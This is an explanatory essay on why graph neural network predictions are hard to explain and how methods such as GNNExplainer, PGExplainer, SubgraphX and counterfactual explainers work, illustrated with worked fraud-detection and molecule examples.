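Deep networks are harder to explain than simple models even when they don't process graphs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) examined how hard it is to find the fewest input values that guarantee an output. For a linear model, sorting the inputs by importance is enough. For decision trees, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large tree, although a person can solve a small one by hand. For networks with several layers, the problem is probably harder still. The smallest change that would reverse an output is easy to find for a decision tree but NP-hard to find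 for a neural network, according to the summary in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical methods usually give approximate ones.

### The answer is a pattern

A graph with 30 edges has as many sets of edges as a table with 30 columns has sets of columns, so the number of possible explanations doesn't by itself make graphs harder to explain. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, count $2^M$ candidate explanations for a graph with $M$ edges, too many to search directly. Molecules in Mutagenicity, a standard dataset labelled by whether each molecule causes genetic mutations, have about 31 bonds (edges) on average, as Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) report in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*. A molecule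 with 30 bonds has more than a billion possible sets of bonds, including 593,775 sets of six.

A column in a table usually means something by itself, so the six most important columns make a usable explanation in any order. Parts of a graph may mean something only in combination. For example, if three accounts pass money round in a circle, only the circle as a whole is suspicious. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that nodes may have no labels, so that only the structure determines the right answer. Scoring such nodes one by one may be meaningless. A method that scores edges separately and reports the top six might return two sides of the circle and four unrelated payments.

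Considering only connected patterns can make the search much smaller, depending on the shape of the graph. A chain of 30 edges has just 25 connected sets of six edges. But if one account has paid 30 others, the edges form a star, and all 593,775 sets of six are connected.

Images also get their meaning from arrangement, since a face is a pattern of pixels. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) describes an image as a graph with a regular grid. A heatmap of the pixels implicitly shows their local connections too, because connected pixels lie side by side, but a heatmap of accounts doesn't show which payments between them mattered. Some methods designed for images can miss connections completely, because they score the numbers in the input, and an edge may have no numbers of its own.

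*Reimagining GNN Explanations with ideas from Tabular Data* (2021) suggests that a rule can sometimes explain a GNN more intuitively than a diagram. "This account shares a phone number with three accounts closed for fraud" is easier to understand than a drawing of the four accounts. But a person or a method first has to find the pattern and put it into words.

### The receptive field grows quickly

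Each round of message passing extends the receptive field by one step. If every account has 10 neighbours and no account is reached twice, the first round reaches 10 other accounts, the second adds 90 and the third adds 810. The table compares this with an image network whose filters each cover three by three pixels.

| Rounds or layers | Accounts that can affect one account's score | Pixels that can affect one position |
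| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 101 | 25 |
| 3 | 911 | 49 |

Image networks often have many more layers than graph networks, so their receptive fields can also become large. An ordinary network that reads a table can use every column from the first layer. But the analyst knows the table's 30 columns in advance, whereas each account in a payment graph has its own set of relevant neighbours, most of which may be unfamiliar to her.

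In real graphs, circles overlap, so three rounds usually reach fewer than 911 accounts. But overlap doesn't reduce the number of routes along which information can reach an account. If every account has ten neighbours and also keeps its own number, there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 routes in three rounds. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) shows that the output of a GNN without nonlinear functions is exactly a sum over such routes. In the earlier example with four accounts, C's score of 17 after two rounds is the sum of A's one report arriving by three routes, B's two reports by three routes, and D's four reports by two routes (3 + 6 + 8). Nonlinear functions make the contributions of different routes depend on one another, so they no longer simply add up.

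Receptive fields grow faster in denser graphs. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) compared three artificial graphs commonly used to test explanation methods. In one, the nodes had more than twice as many connections as in the other two, and the average receptive field was at least ten times larger.

A limited receptive field can also make explanation easier. Computing the Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP, in principle requires testing the model on every combination of inputs, or about a billion tests for a molecule with 30 atoms. GraphSHAP-IQ, a method from *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), needs only the combinations within each atom's receptive field. If the largest receptive field contains ten atoms, the number of tests falls to about 31,000 (30 × 1,024). On standard datasets, the amount of computation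 grew only in proportion to the size of the graph.

This advantage disappears when receptive fields are large. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reports that GraphSHAP-IQ could handle fewer than 30% of the graphs in a protein dataset. An exact explanation may therefore take less computation for a sparse graph with few rounds of message passing than for a table of the same size fed to an ordinary neural network, but it may take far too much for a dense graph.

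### Credit is hard to divide between nodes and edges

After one round of message passing in the four-account example, C scores 7, and 4 of those points come from D. If the analyst deletes D's fraud reports, C's score falls to 3. It also falls to 3 if she keeps the reports and deletes the connection between C and D. Measured by deletion, the reports and the connection are each worth 4 points, but deleting both also lowers the score by only 4. The Shapley formula would give them 2 points each, but that split is a convention for sharing credit that the network's computation doesn't require.

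Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a model that multiplies a feature term by a structure term. If these are $3 + x$ and $2 + u$, then

$$(3 + x)(2 + u) = 6 + 2x + 3u + xu$$

The product contains a constant, a part due to the feature $x$, a part due to the structure $u$, and a part that depends on both. With $x = u = 1$, the total is 12, and 1 point of that comes from the part that depends on both. Doubling the first factor and halving the second would leave every prediction the same, so the size of either factor has no fixed meaning.

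To separate these parts, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues built a graph model called AMIGA. It describes each atom by its type and its motifs, the small recurring patterns of connected nodes that it belongs to. For one molecule in Mutagenicity, atom types contributed -0.70 to the score, motifs 0.12, and combinations of the two -2.25. With a constant of 0.67, the total was -2.16, which in this model points towards the molecule being mutagenic. Most of the combined effect came from three bromine atoms in the same kind of motif. For a fluorine atom, the combined effect with that motif has the opposite sign, so listing bromine and the motif as separate causes would misrepresent how the model reached its score.

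Credit is hard to divide in any model whose inputs interact. The decision tree above flags an account only if it is new and has sent a large sum, so neither fact alone explains the flag. In a GNN, however, message passing itself creates this kind of interaction, because a neighbour's features can reach an account only through a connection. Features and connections therefore interact even in a network with no nonlinear functions.

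### Edges have no small changes and no blank value

Many explanation methods make a small change to an input and measure how much the output changes. This suits images, because one pixel can become slightly darker without changing what the picture shows. But replacing one atom or bond can turn a molecule into a different substance or make it chemically impossible, as Baldassarre and Azizpour note. Similarly, a method can't slightly change whether a payment between two accounts happened.

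A method can get round this by giving the edge an artificial weight $w$, where 1 means the edge is present and 0 means it is absent. If the edge between C and D has weight $w$, D's score after two rounds is

$$4 + 3w + 4w^2$$

With the edge fully present, this gives the original score of 11. Deleting the edge lowers D's score to 4, a drop of 7, but the slope of the formula with the edge fully present is 11, which suggests a drop of 11. The formula contains a square because the same edge carries information in both rounds. He and Mishne point out that, for this reason, even a linear GNN can respond nonlinearly to its edge weights.

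To find out which edges matter, some methods give them weights between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues warn that these fractional weights can add new meaning or noise to the graph. At a weight of 0.5, D would score 6.5, but no account ever made half a payment, so nothing in the training data shows whether this score is sensible. Deleting the edge avoids fractions, but it can change the rest of the computation, which complicates tests of faithfulness.

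Tables can have the same problem. A customer's country can't change slightly, and there may be no neutral value to replace it with. Some information on a graph's edges, such as the size of a payment, can change in small steps. The difficulty therefore comes from inputs that can't change gradually. Many tables can do without such inputs, but every graph has them, because a connection is either present or absent.

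### Explanations of different cases don't line up

In a table, the same column always holds the account's age, so a developer can average that column's attributions across 10,000 flagged accounts to find out how much age usually matters. The nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so node 3 in one graph doesn't correspond to node 3 in another. Yuan and colleagues add that graphs, unlike images, can't be resized to have the same number of nodes and edges.

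Before comparing two explanation subgraphs, the developer has to decide which nodes in one correspond to which nodes in the other. There are 720 ways to pair the nodes of two six-node subgraphs, and about 2.4 quintillion ways for two twenty-node subgraphs. Luo and colleagues criticise GNNExplainer, an influential early explanation method, for treating every case separately. To find a motif shared by several cases, GNNExplainer needs extra steps, such as choosing a representative case and aligning the others with it.

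Even a good alignment may produce few exact matches. One fraud ring might use five accounts, and the next might use seven with an extra intermediary. GnnXemplar explains a GNN through representative nodes because exact patterns seldom recur in large real graphs. Molecules are more regular. A nitro group, for example, always consists of a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms.

Averaging heatmaps of photographs also works badly if faces appear in different places. But a developer who looks through twenty heatmaps can quickly see that they all highlight faces. Twenty diagrams of payments are harder to compare, partly because software can draw the same pattern in many different ways. This difficulty mostly affects systemic oversight. Developers can still average the attributions of node features, such as the age of an account, but the average won't show how the accounts were connected.

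### Six accounts in a ring or in two triangles

People may notice structure in an explanation that the model cannot detect. Suppose six accounts each have one past fraud report and have exchanged payments with exactly two others. They could form a ring of six or two separate triangles. An analyst can immediately see the difference, which may matter because three accounts that pay only one another form a closed group.

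In each round, every account adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, as in the earlier example.

| | Ring of six | Two triangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 for each account | 1 for each account |
| After round one | 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 | 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 |
| After round two | 3 + (3 + 3) = 9 | 3 + (3 + 3) = 9 |
| After round three | 9 + (9 + 9) = 27 | 9 + (9 + 9) = 27 |
| Total for the graph | 162 | 162 |

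Learned weights and nonlinear functions don't help distinguish the accounts. Every account starts with the same number and receives the same messages from two identical neighbours, so the formula must give them all the same result in every round. Bahi notes that adding layers does not overcome such limits.

Researchers describe the general limit using the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure for telling graphs apart. As *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) explains, the test first colours nodes by their features. It then repeatedly recolours each node based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours. If the test can't distinguish two graphs, neither can any message-passing GNN. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) gives a family of such pairs, in which one graph is a large ring and the other is two smaller rings with the same total number of nodes.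 According to Bahi, the limit also affects chemistry, where a GNN can fail to distinguish different molecules.

*The expressive power of kth-order invariant graph networks* (2020) attributes the limit mainly to the nodes being anonymous, so that two nodes with the same features count as equivalent. Real accounts differ in age, balance and history, and one difference can be enough to tell the graphs apart. If one of the six accounts has two fraud reports instead of one, the scores after two rounds are 12, 11, 11, 10, 10 and 9 in the ring, and 12, 12, 12, 9, 9 and 9 in the triangles. Both totals are still 63, but a network could count the accounts that score above 11 and get a different number for each graph.

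If the accounts have no distinguishing features, this limit can mislead the analyst. Suppose an explanation marks three accounts that form a triangle. She may reasonably conclude that the model flagged them for passing money in a circle, when it could detect only that each had two partners with similar records. Even if the explanation marked the right accounts and payments, she would have misunderstood the model, and she might then trust it to catch other circles, which it can't do.

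This limit comes from message passing on graphs, although people can also read too much into a heatmap of a photograph. Developers can work around the limit by adding information about each node's position or surroundings to its features, such as the number of triangles it belongs to. An analyst who wants to interpret the shape of an explanation subgraph therefore needs to know whether the developers added this information.

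### Some graphs are easy to explain

How intuitive a graph is depends on the graph and the reader, although Yuan and colleagues describe graphs as less intuitive than images and text. Chemists have names for many small groups of atoms and know what those groups do. If an explanation marks a nitro group in a molecule that the model classifies as mutagenic, a chemist can compare it with what is known about such groups. A heatmap spread across the background of a photograph may be much harder to interpret.

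GNNs can also be easier to inspect from the inside. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) searched for simple descriptions of when individual neurons are active. In a GNN trained on molecules, they found some neurons that responded to nitro groups and others to carbon rings. They judged these concepts more interpretable than those from earlier work on image and language models, and attributed this to GNNs having few layers (theirs had at most three).

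This comparison is informal, since the earlier studies used different tasks and concepts. A simple description may also explain little. In a GNN that predicted film genres from networks of collaborators, one neuron responded to people with at most seven connections and made a prediction of action more likely, while another responded to people with at most five and made romance more likely. A reader learns exactly what these neurons detect, but not why a person's number of connections should indicate a genre.

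Even a small GNN can have a complicated explanation, because it applies the same few weights to every account in the receptive field. GNNs are often tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of weights. The GNNs that Longa and colleagues tested had two or three message-passing layers, mostly with 30 numbers per node.

How hard a GNN is to explain also depends on its type. Longa and colleagues applied ten explanation methods to several types, all trained to recognise the same pattern in the same graphs. The graph isomorphism network was the hardest to explain. The researchers could not readily say why, but the graphs can't be the cause because they were the same for every type.

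AMIGA is a graph model whose scores split exactly into readable parts, but it is somewhat less accurate than a graph isomorphism network. If one mutagenic and one harmless molecule are drawn at random, AMIGA ranks them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 87% for the graph isomorphism network. A chemist might accept the lower accuracy to get an exact explanation.

### Some tasks don't need the graph

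Several studies have found that GNNs do about as well without the graph they were given. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) trained three standard types of GNN on 13 popular datasets, and on versions with altered edges or features. The GNNs did clearly better on the original version than on all the altered ones for only three datasets. The researchers rated the graph structure as uninformative for six. On one dataset of enzymes, the GNNs did better with no edges.

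Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, found something similar in two common tests of fake-news detection. On the larger one, a network that ignored all connections was 90.8% accurate. Four of the five GNNs were less than one percentage point better, and the fifth reached 96.1%. Randomly rewiring the edges made little difference, but shuffling the node features made performance much worse. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) reports that removing every edge barely affected the accuracy of several biomedical GNNs. Across 26 datasets, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, found that simple models were often competitive with message passing.

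If a model that ignores the edges works equally well, the bank can use it and avoid the problems that connections cause. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Position* that anyone proposing a new graph benchmark report how well models do on the node features alone. A bank could run the same test before buying a GNN.

However, the comparison shows whether the task needs the graph, not whether a particular GNN uses it. Coupette and colleagues trained new models on the altered data, and a model trained with edges may rely on them even if it could have performed as well without them. The enzyme result suggests that this happens. If the GNNs did better without edges, those trained with edges were probably using them and performing worse as a result, which a developer would want an explanation to reveal.

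Some tasks do need the graph, as Sharma's test with a fraud ring showed. If the bank buys a GNN to catch rings like this, the connections are what the analyst most needs to understand.

### In what sense is a GNN harder to explain?

When a GNN's prediction depends on how items are connected, people have more trouble putting the explanation into words, checking it and applying it to other cases. But a GNN doesn't always take more computation to explain than another neural network, and its internal workings may be simpler than those of an image or language model.

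With the linear model, the analyst can see that the account's age added 3 points and expect the same for every other new account. With the GNN, she may have a diagram of forty accounts, and she has to work out which connections mattered together and whether the model could detect the pattern she notices. What she learns may not apply to the next case, which has different accounts and connections.

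This problem is much larger in some fields than in others. A chemist looking at a small molecule may recognise the marked atoms at once and know from earlier experiments what they do, while a bank analyst often has no name for the pattern she sees and no reliable record of what it meant in the past.

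## How do the main methods for explaining graph neural networks work?

The main methods for explaining GNNs produce different kinds of explanation. Some score each edge by how much it contributed to the output. Others look for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the output, or for the smallest change that would reverse it. A few describe the patterns the model relies on across a whole class of cases. One prediction can therefore have several correct explanations that look quite different, and an overseer who mistakes one kind for another can misinterpret it.

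### Scoring edges one at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, deletes one edge, reruns the GNN and uses the drop in the output as that edge's score. It then restores the edge and moves on to the next.

Suppose an account has made two payments, each to an account that the bank has closed for fraud. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be 1 if the payment is in the graph and 0 if it isn't, and let an output of 1 mean that the model flags the account. A model that flags the account only if it made both payments computes

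$$f = e_1 \times e_2$$

A model that flags the account if it made either payment computes

$$f = e_1 + e_2 - e_1 \times e_2$$

Both models flag this account. If a model requires both payments, deleting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each payment scores 1. If either payment is enough, deleting one leaves the output at 1, so each payment scores 0.

An analyst who sees two zeros would conclude that the payments to closed accounts had nothing to do with the flag. She might clear the account as a false alarm, although the model flagged it only because of those payments. If she sees two scores of 1 instead, she might wrongly think each payment was enough by itself and expect the model to flag accounts that made only one. Those scores also add up to 2, twice the output they are meant to explain.

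A gradient is faster to compute because a single backward pass through the network gives it for every edge. It measures how quickly the output changes as an edge's weight starts to fall from 1, but it is wrong in the same ways here. The gradient for the first payment is $e_2 = 1$ when both payments are necessary and $1 - e_2 = 0$ when either is enough. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) add in *GNNExplainer* that a gradient on a graph can be very large over a tiny range of weights, so it may poorly predict what happens when an edge is removed.

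A graph attention network already computes a weight for each neighbour, but these weights are a limited explanation of any one prediction because, as Ying and colleagues point out, the network uses the same weights for every prediction. A payment between two accounts may matter a great deal for one account's score and not at all for another's, but its attention weight is the same for both.

### Sharing the credit

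The Shapley value avoids the double zero by considering what each edge adds in different circumstances. For two edges, it averages what the first payment adds when it is alone and what it adds when the other is already there:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big]$$

The answer is one half whether both payments are necessary (half of 0 plus half of 1) or either one is enough (half of 1 plus half of 0).

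Integrated Gradients gets there by another route. It raises the weights of all the edges together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_1}(t,t)\,dt$$

The gradient at weight $t$ is $t$ when both payments are necessary and $1-t$ when either is enough. Both average to one half.

| Score for each payment | Both necessary | Either enough |
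| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting one edge | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the full graph | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ |

Both payments now appear in the explanation, and their scores add up to the output. However, the analyst can't tell the two models apart from these scores, because each payment scores one half in both models. She also needs a score for the pair, such as the interaction $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which is 1 when the output requires both payments and -1 when either one is enough.

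Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can divide credit differently. If information has to cross the second edge in two rounds of message passing, the output may contain a term such as $e_1 \times e_2^2$. Integrated Gradients gives the first edge a third of that term and the second two thirds, while the Shapley value gives each a half, and both divisions add up to the whole term.

The exact Shapley calculation is often too slow, so practical methods sample edge combinations. According to *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods on a particle-physics task, GNNShap drops edges that can't carry a message to the node being explained, samples sets of edges of every size, and reweights the results so that the estimates are right on average. *TN-SHAP-G* fits a compact approximation to the GNN's responses and calculates exact Shapley values and interactions for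 that approximation, which may differ from the GNN.

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the Shapley value is not ideal for graphs. The standard formula averages over every combination of edges or nodes, whether or not they are connected, so it ignores the graph's structure.

### Finding a part of the graph that is enough

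GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that leads the model to the same answer as the full graph. In its original form, it maximises the mutual information between the model's answer $Y$ and the subgraph $G_S$, which is how much the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the answer:

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

The first term, the uncertainty without the subgraph, is constant for a trained model, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model most certain of its answer.

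There are far too many subgraphs to try, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, called a soft mask. It multiplies the messages along each edge by its weight and adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss. In the form that He and Mishne give, the loss amounts to

$$-\log P(y \mid w) + \alpha \sum_{e} w_e + \beta H(w)$$

$P(y \mid w)$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer $y$ when the mask is applied. The middle term penalizes every edge that the mask keeps. $H(w)$ is an entropy term, highest when the weights are 0.5 and zero when they are all 0 or 1, so penalizing it pushes each weight toward 0 or 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these penalties. At the end, GNNExplainer discards the edges with low weights and returns the rest. It can learn a similar mask for node features.

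For example, suppose a flagged account has 20 payments around it and $\alpha$ is 0.02. Every weight below is 0 or 1, so the entropy term is zero.

| Payments kept | Probability of fraud | $-\log P$ | Size penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

GNNExplainer would select the four payments. Without the penalty for size, it would have kept all 20. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) calls the whole graph a trivial solution because it is always the most informative about the answer and explains nothing. But the penalty also makes the explanation's size depend partly on a setting that a person chose.

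In the example with two payments, GNNExplainer with a small $\alpha$ keeps both if both are necessary. If either is enough, the loss is lowest when it keeps one and drops the other, and which one it keeps depends on the random starting weights. The analyst then sees one payment to a closed account, with no hint of the other. If the customer shows that this payment was an innocent mistake, the analyst may clear an account that the model would have flagged without it.

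### What GNNExplainer has in common with a gradient

He and Mishne showed that GNNExplainer often does little more than check the sign of each edge's gradient. The best weight for an edge is 1 if strengthening it always makes the original answer more likely, and 0 if strengthening it always makes that answer less likely. For a one-layer linear GNN, they proved that the mutual information is highest when the explanation contains exactly the edges that support the answer.

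One test used graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten were blue and the rest were grey. A GNN predicted whether each node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to those made by keeping every edge with a positive gradient, with an average similarity of 0.998 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On a harder task with a four-layer GNN, the similarity was 0.85.

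GNNExplainer therefore tends to lose information about how strong each reason is and which edges count against the answer. A strong reason and a weak one can both end up with a weight near 1. Evidence against the answer ends up near 0, as do edges that have no effect. Suppose an account has paid two accounts closed for fraud but has also received a salary for ten years, which lowered its score. The analyst would see the two payments but not the salary, which might have made her doubt the flag. He and Mishne found a remedy for models with two possible answers. They ran GNNExplainer again with the opposite answer as the target and subtracted the second mask from the first, which gave scores that closely matched the raw gradients.

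The argument holds exactly only if an edge's gradient keeps the same sign at every weight. Few edges broke this condition when the GNNs made predictions about single nodes, but almost all did when the predictions were about whole graphs. The theory also mostly concerns linear networks and treats each edge separately, so it doesn't cover cases where edges depend on one another.

He and Mishne also showed that gradients and deletions always agree in a linear GNN if a method treats each round of message passing separately. In the earlier example with four accounts, the edge between C and D had a gradient of 11, but deleting it lowered D's score by only 7. If the edge has a separate weight for each round, $w_1$ and $w_2$, D's score is

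$$4 + 3w_2 + 4w_1w_2$$

Deleting the edge only in round two lowers the score by 7, and deleting it only in round one lowers it by 4. The gradients for the two rounds are also 7 and 4. The gradient for the whole edge is their sum, 11, which counts the 4 points that depend on the edge in both rounds twice.

### A loophole in the information objective

A common way to state the aim of an explanation is that it should contain as much information as possible about the answer $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the graph $G$. Researchers call this the graph information bottleneck and write it as

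$$\min_{G_S}\; I(G, G_S) - \alpha\, I(G_S, Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits. It sounds like a good description of a short, relevant explanation. But when the graph determines the answer, a useless explanation can achieve the best possible score.

Suppose every account in a bank's data has a salary payment and a rent payment, and half of the accounts are fraudulent. An explanation method could mark the salary payment whenever the model's answer is "fraud" and the rent payment whenever it is "legitimate". Anyone who knew this code could work out the answer from the explanation, so the explanation contains one bit of information about the answer. It contains no other information about the graph, so its information about the graph is also one bit.

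An honest method might show which of four equally common fraud patterns the account fits, and show nothing for legitimate accounts. Its explanation would also contain one bit about the answer, but two bits about the graph, because it distinguishes between the patterns. The objective penalises the extra bit, which is the part the analyst needs.

GNNExplainer largely closes this loophole because it feeds the subgraph back into the model being explained. A salary payment on its own is unlikely to make a good fraud model predict "fraud", so marking it would produce a high loss. Developers adopted this version because it is easier to compute, but it also ties the explanation to the model's behaviour. The protection depends on the model giving sensible outputs for small fragments of a graph, which may be unlike anything in its training data. If a fragment produces the right answer by accident,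 the loss will still be low.

### Training one network to explain many cases

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each case it explains. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains a second, smaller neural network that can explain new cases without further training.

For each edge, the explainer network receives the embeddings that the GNN computed for the nodes at both ends. If the prediction concerns a single node, the network also receives that node's embedding, because the same payment may matter for one account and not for another. It returns a number $\omega$, which it converts into a probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. For example, an $\omega$ of 2 becomes 88%.

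During training, PGExplainer has to sample edges using these probabilities, but a yes-or-no choice has no gradient to learn from. It therefore draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes a weight

$$\hat{e} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the "temperature" $\tau$ is low, nearly all the weights land close to 0 or 1, so the sample resembles a real choice of edges. PGExplainer runs the GNN on the sampled graph, compares the answer with the original, and updates the explainer network. It does this for many cases, so the network learns what important edges have in common.

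Luo and colleagues see this as a way to make explanations reflect the whole model, because every case shares the same explainer network. This should also make the explanations more consistent, which a bank might prefer. But fraud methods change, so an explainer network trained on last year's cases may mark the edges that used to matter, even if the GNN flagged a new scheme for a different reason. PGExplainer also decides on each edge separately given the embeddings, so its sampling step has no mechanism for choosing two edges together when they matter only as a pair.

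### Searching for a connected group

The methods above can return scattered edges that the analyst has to piece together. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which is designed to return a single connected group of nodes.

SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps the largest piece. When the remaining group of nodes is small enough, it records the group's score and returns to the whole graph to try another sequence of removals. At first, its search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, favors sequences it has rarely tried. Later it concentrates on those that have scored well. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 rounds of removals in their experiments and considered at most 12 nodes for removal at each step, so the search could miss the best group.

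To score a group, SubgraphX computes a Shapley value that treats the whole group as one player and each nearby node as another. It draws random sets $S_t$ of the nearby nodes and averages what the group adds to them:

$$\text{score}(G_i) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(S_t \cup G_i) - f(S_t)\big]$$

Nodes outside the set keep their connections but have all their features set to zero. The calculation includes only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the group, which made it about 11 times faster in one test.

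Scoring a group as a unit solves part of the problem with the two payments. Together they score 1 whether both are necessary or either is enough, so they aren't scored as unimportant, but the score doesn't show which of the two is true. SubgraphX also requires the group to be connected. If a molecule has a harmful group of atoms at each end, SubgraphX must either leave one out or include the harmless atoms between them.

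### The smallest change that reverses the output

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the fewest edges whose deletion would change the model's prediction for a single node.

CF-GNNExplainer also starts with a weight for every edge, but it rounds each weight to 0 or 1 before running the GNN, so it always tests a graph with whole edges. The loss is equivalent to

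$$\mathbb{1}[\text{answer unchanged}] \times \log P(y) + \beta \times (\text{edges deleted})$$

As long as the model gives its original answer $y$, the first part pushes the method to make that answer less likely. Once the answer changes, only the penalty for deleted edges remains, which favors putting edges back. The method repeats this process a fixed number of times and returns the smallest set of deleted edges that changed the answer.

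On three artificial datasets, CF-GNNExplainer found a counterfactual for most nodes and deleted fewer than three edges on average. Its accuracy was at least 94%, measured against patterns that the datasets' designers had planted. Lucic and colleagues note that, unlike GNNExplainer, it doesn't require the user to choose the size of the explanation in advance.

In the two-payment example, the counterfactual method gives the opposite result to GNNExplainer. If both payments are necessary, deleting one is enough to clear the account, so the explanation includes only one. If either payment is enough, the method has to delete both, so the explanation includes both. An analyst who had both the smallest sufficient subgraph and the smallest counterfactual could therefore tell which model she was dealing with, although either one alone may leave out a payment that matters.

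A counterfactual that only deletes edges can't explain a flag that depends on something missing, such as an account never having received a salary. XPlore, from *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), can also add edges and change node features. It uses the model's gradients to find small changes that reverse the answer. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also argues that explanations with added edges can be useful.

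Allowing additions makes the search much larger. A molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds has 30 possible deletions but 405 possible additions, one for every pair of atoms without a bond, and many of these would be chemically impossible. Counterfactuals are also hard to distinguish from attacks, since both are small changes that alter the model's answer. Lucic and colleagues distinguish them partly by intent, but a method that searches hard enough may find a quirk of the model that has little to do with how it normally decides.

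### What the model looks for in a class

A developer would have to read many explanations of single molecules to learn what a GNN generally treats as a sign of mutagenicity. Model-level methods try to identify such signs directly.

XGNN trains an agent by reinforcement learning to build a graph piece by piece, rewarding it when the GNN becomes more confident that the graph belongs to the chosen class. Someone has to write rules to keep the result realistic, such as a limit on the number of bonds an atom can have. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, replaced the agent and the rules with an objective that the method can optimise using gradients:

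$$\max_G\; \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the GNN's score for class $c$ and $\psi(G)$ is its embedding of the graph. The second term rewards graphs whose embedding points in the same direction as $\bar{\psi}_c$, the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. This discourages graphs that score highly but are unlike any in the training data. The constant $\mu$ sets the weight of this term.

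The result is a graph that the model strongly associates with the class. It can expose a flaw in the model, for instance if the graph generated for "mutagenic" contains none of the groups that chemists consider harmful. But the graph may not match any real molecule, and it shows only one pattern when a class may have several unrelated ones.

GLGExplainer explains a GNN with a logical rule instead of a drawing of a graph. It collects explanation subgraphs for many cases, groups similar ones, and learns a rule that combines those groups to reproduce the GNN's answers. For a mutagenicity model, the rule might be "contains a nitro group or an amino group". Such a rule can cover several patterns, but any faults in the subgraphs carry over to it.

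Wang and Shen describe a situation where they think only a model-level method can be faithful. Some GNNs output "legitimate" by default and need evidence only to output "fraud". If such a model misses a theft, no payment in the graph caused that output. A method that explains single cases will still mark some payments, and an analyst investigating the missed theft could waste time on them.

### Edges that work together, and masks with side effects

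Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, address interacting edges by deleting whole groups at once. In their example, the nitro group, each bond means little alone, so the bonds' separate scores add up to much less than the effect of removing the group.

SeeExplainer picks the best-connected nodes as centres, assigns the other nodes to them, and keeps splitting the groups as long as this makes them more densely connected. It then deletes each group and each edge between groups in turn, and the explanation includes those that matter more than an average single edge. If both payments to closed accounts fall into the same group, deleting that group shows that they matter, even when either payment is enough. If they fall into different groups, SeeExplainer can miss them, just as single-edge deletion does. The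 groups are based on the shape of the graph, so they may not match the combinations that the model responds to.

Chen, Xia and colleagues report that SeeExplainer had the best fidelity score, an estimate of faithfulness, among seven methods on all ten of their datasets. They also report near-perfect stability, meaning that the score hardly changes with the requested explanation size. This is true almost by design, because SeeExplainer chooses the size itself. This stability doesn't show that two nearly identical graphs would get similar explanations. The fidelity comparison may also be unfair if the other methods had to keep to sizes that SeeExplainer could ignore.

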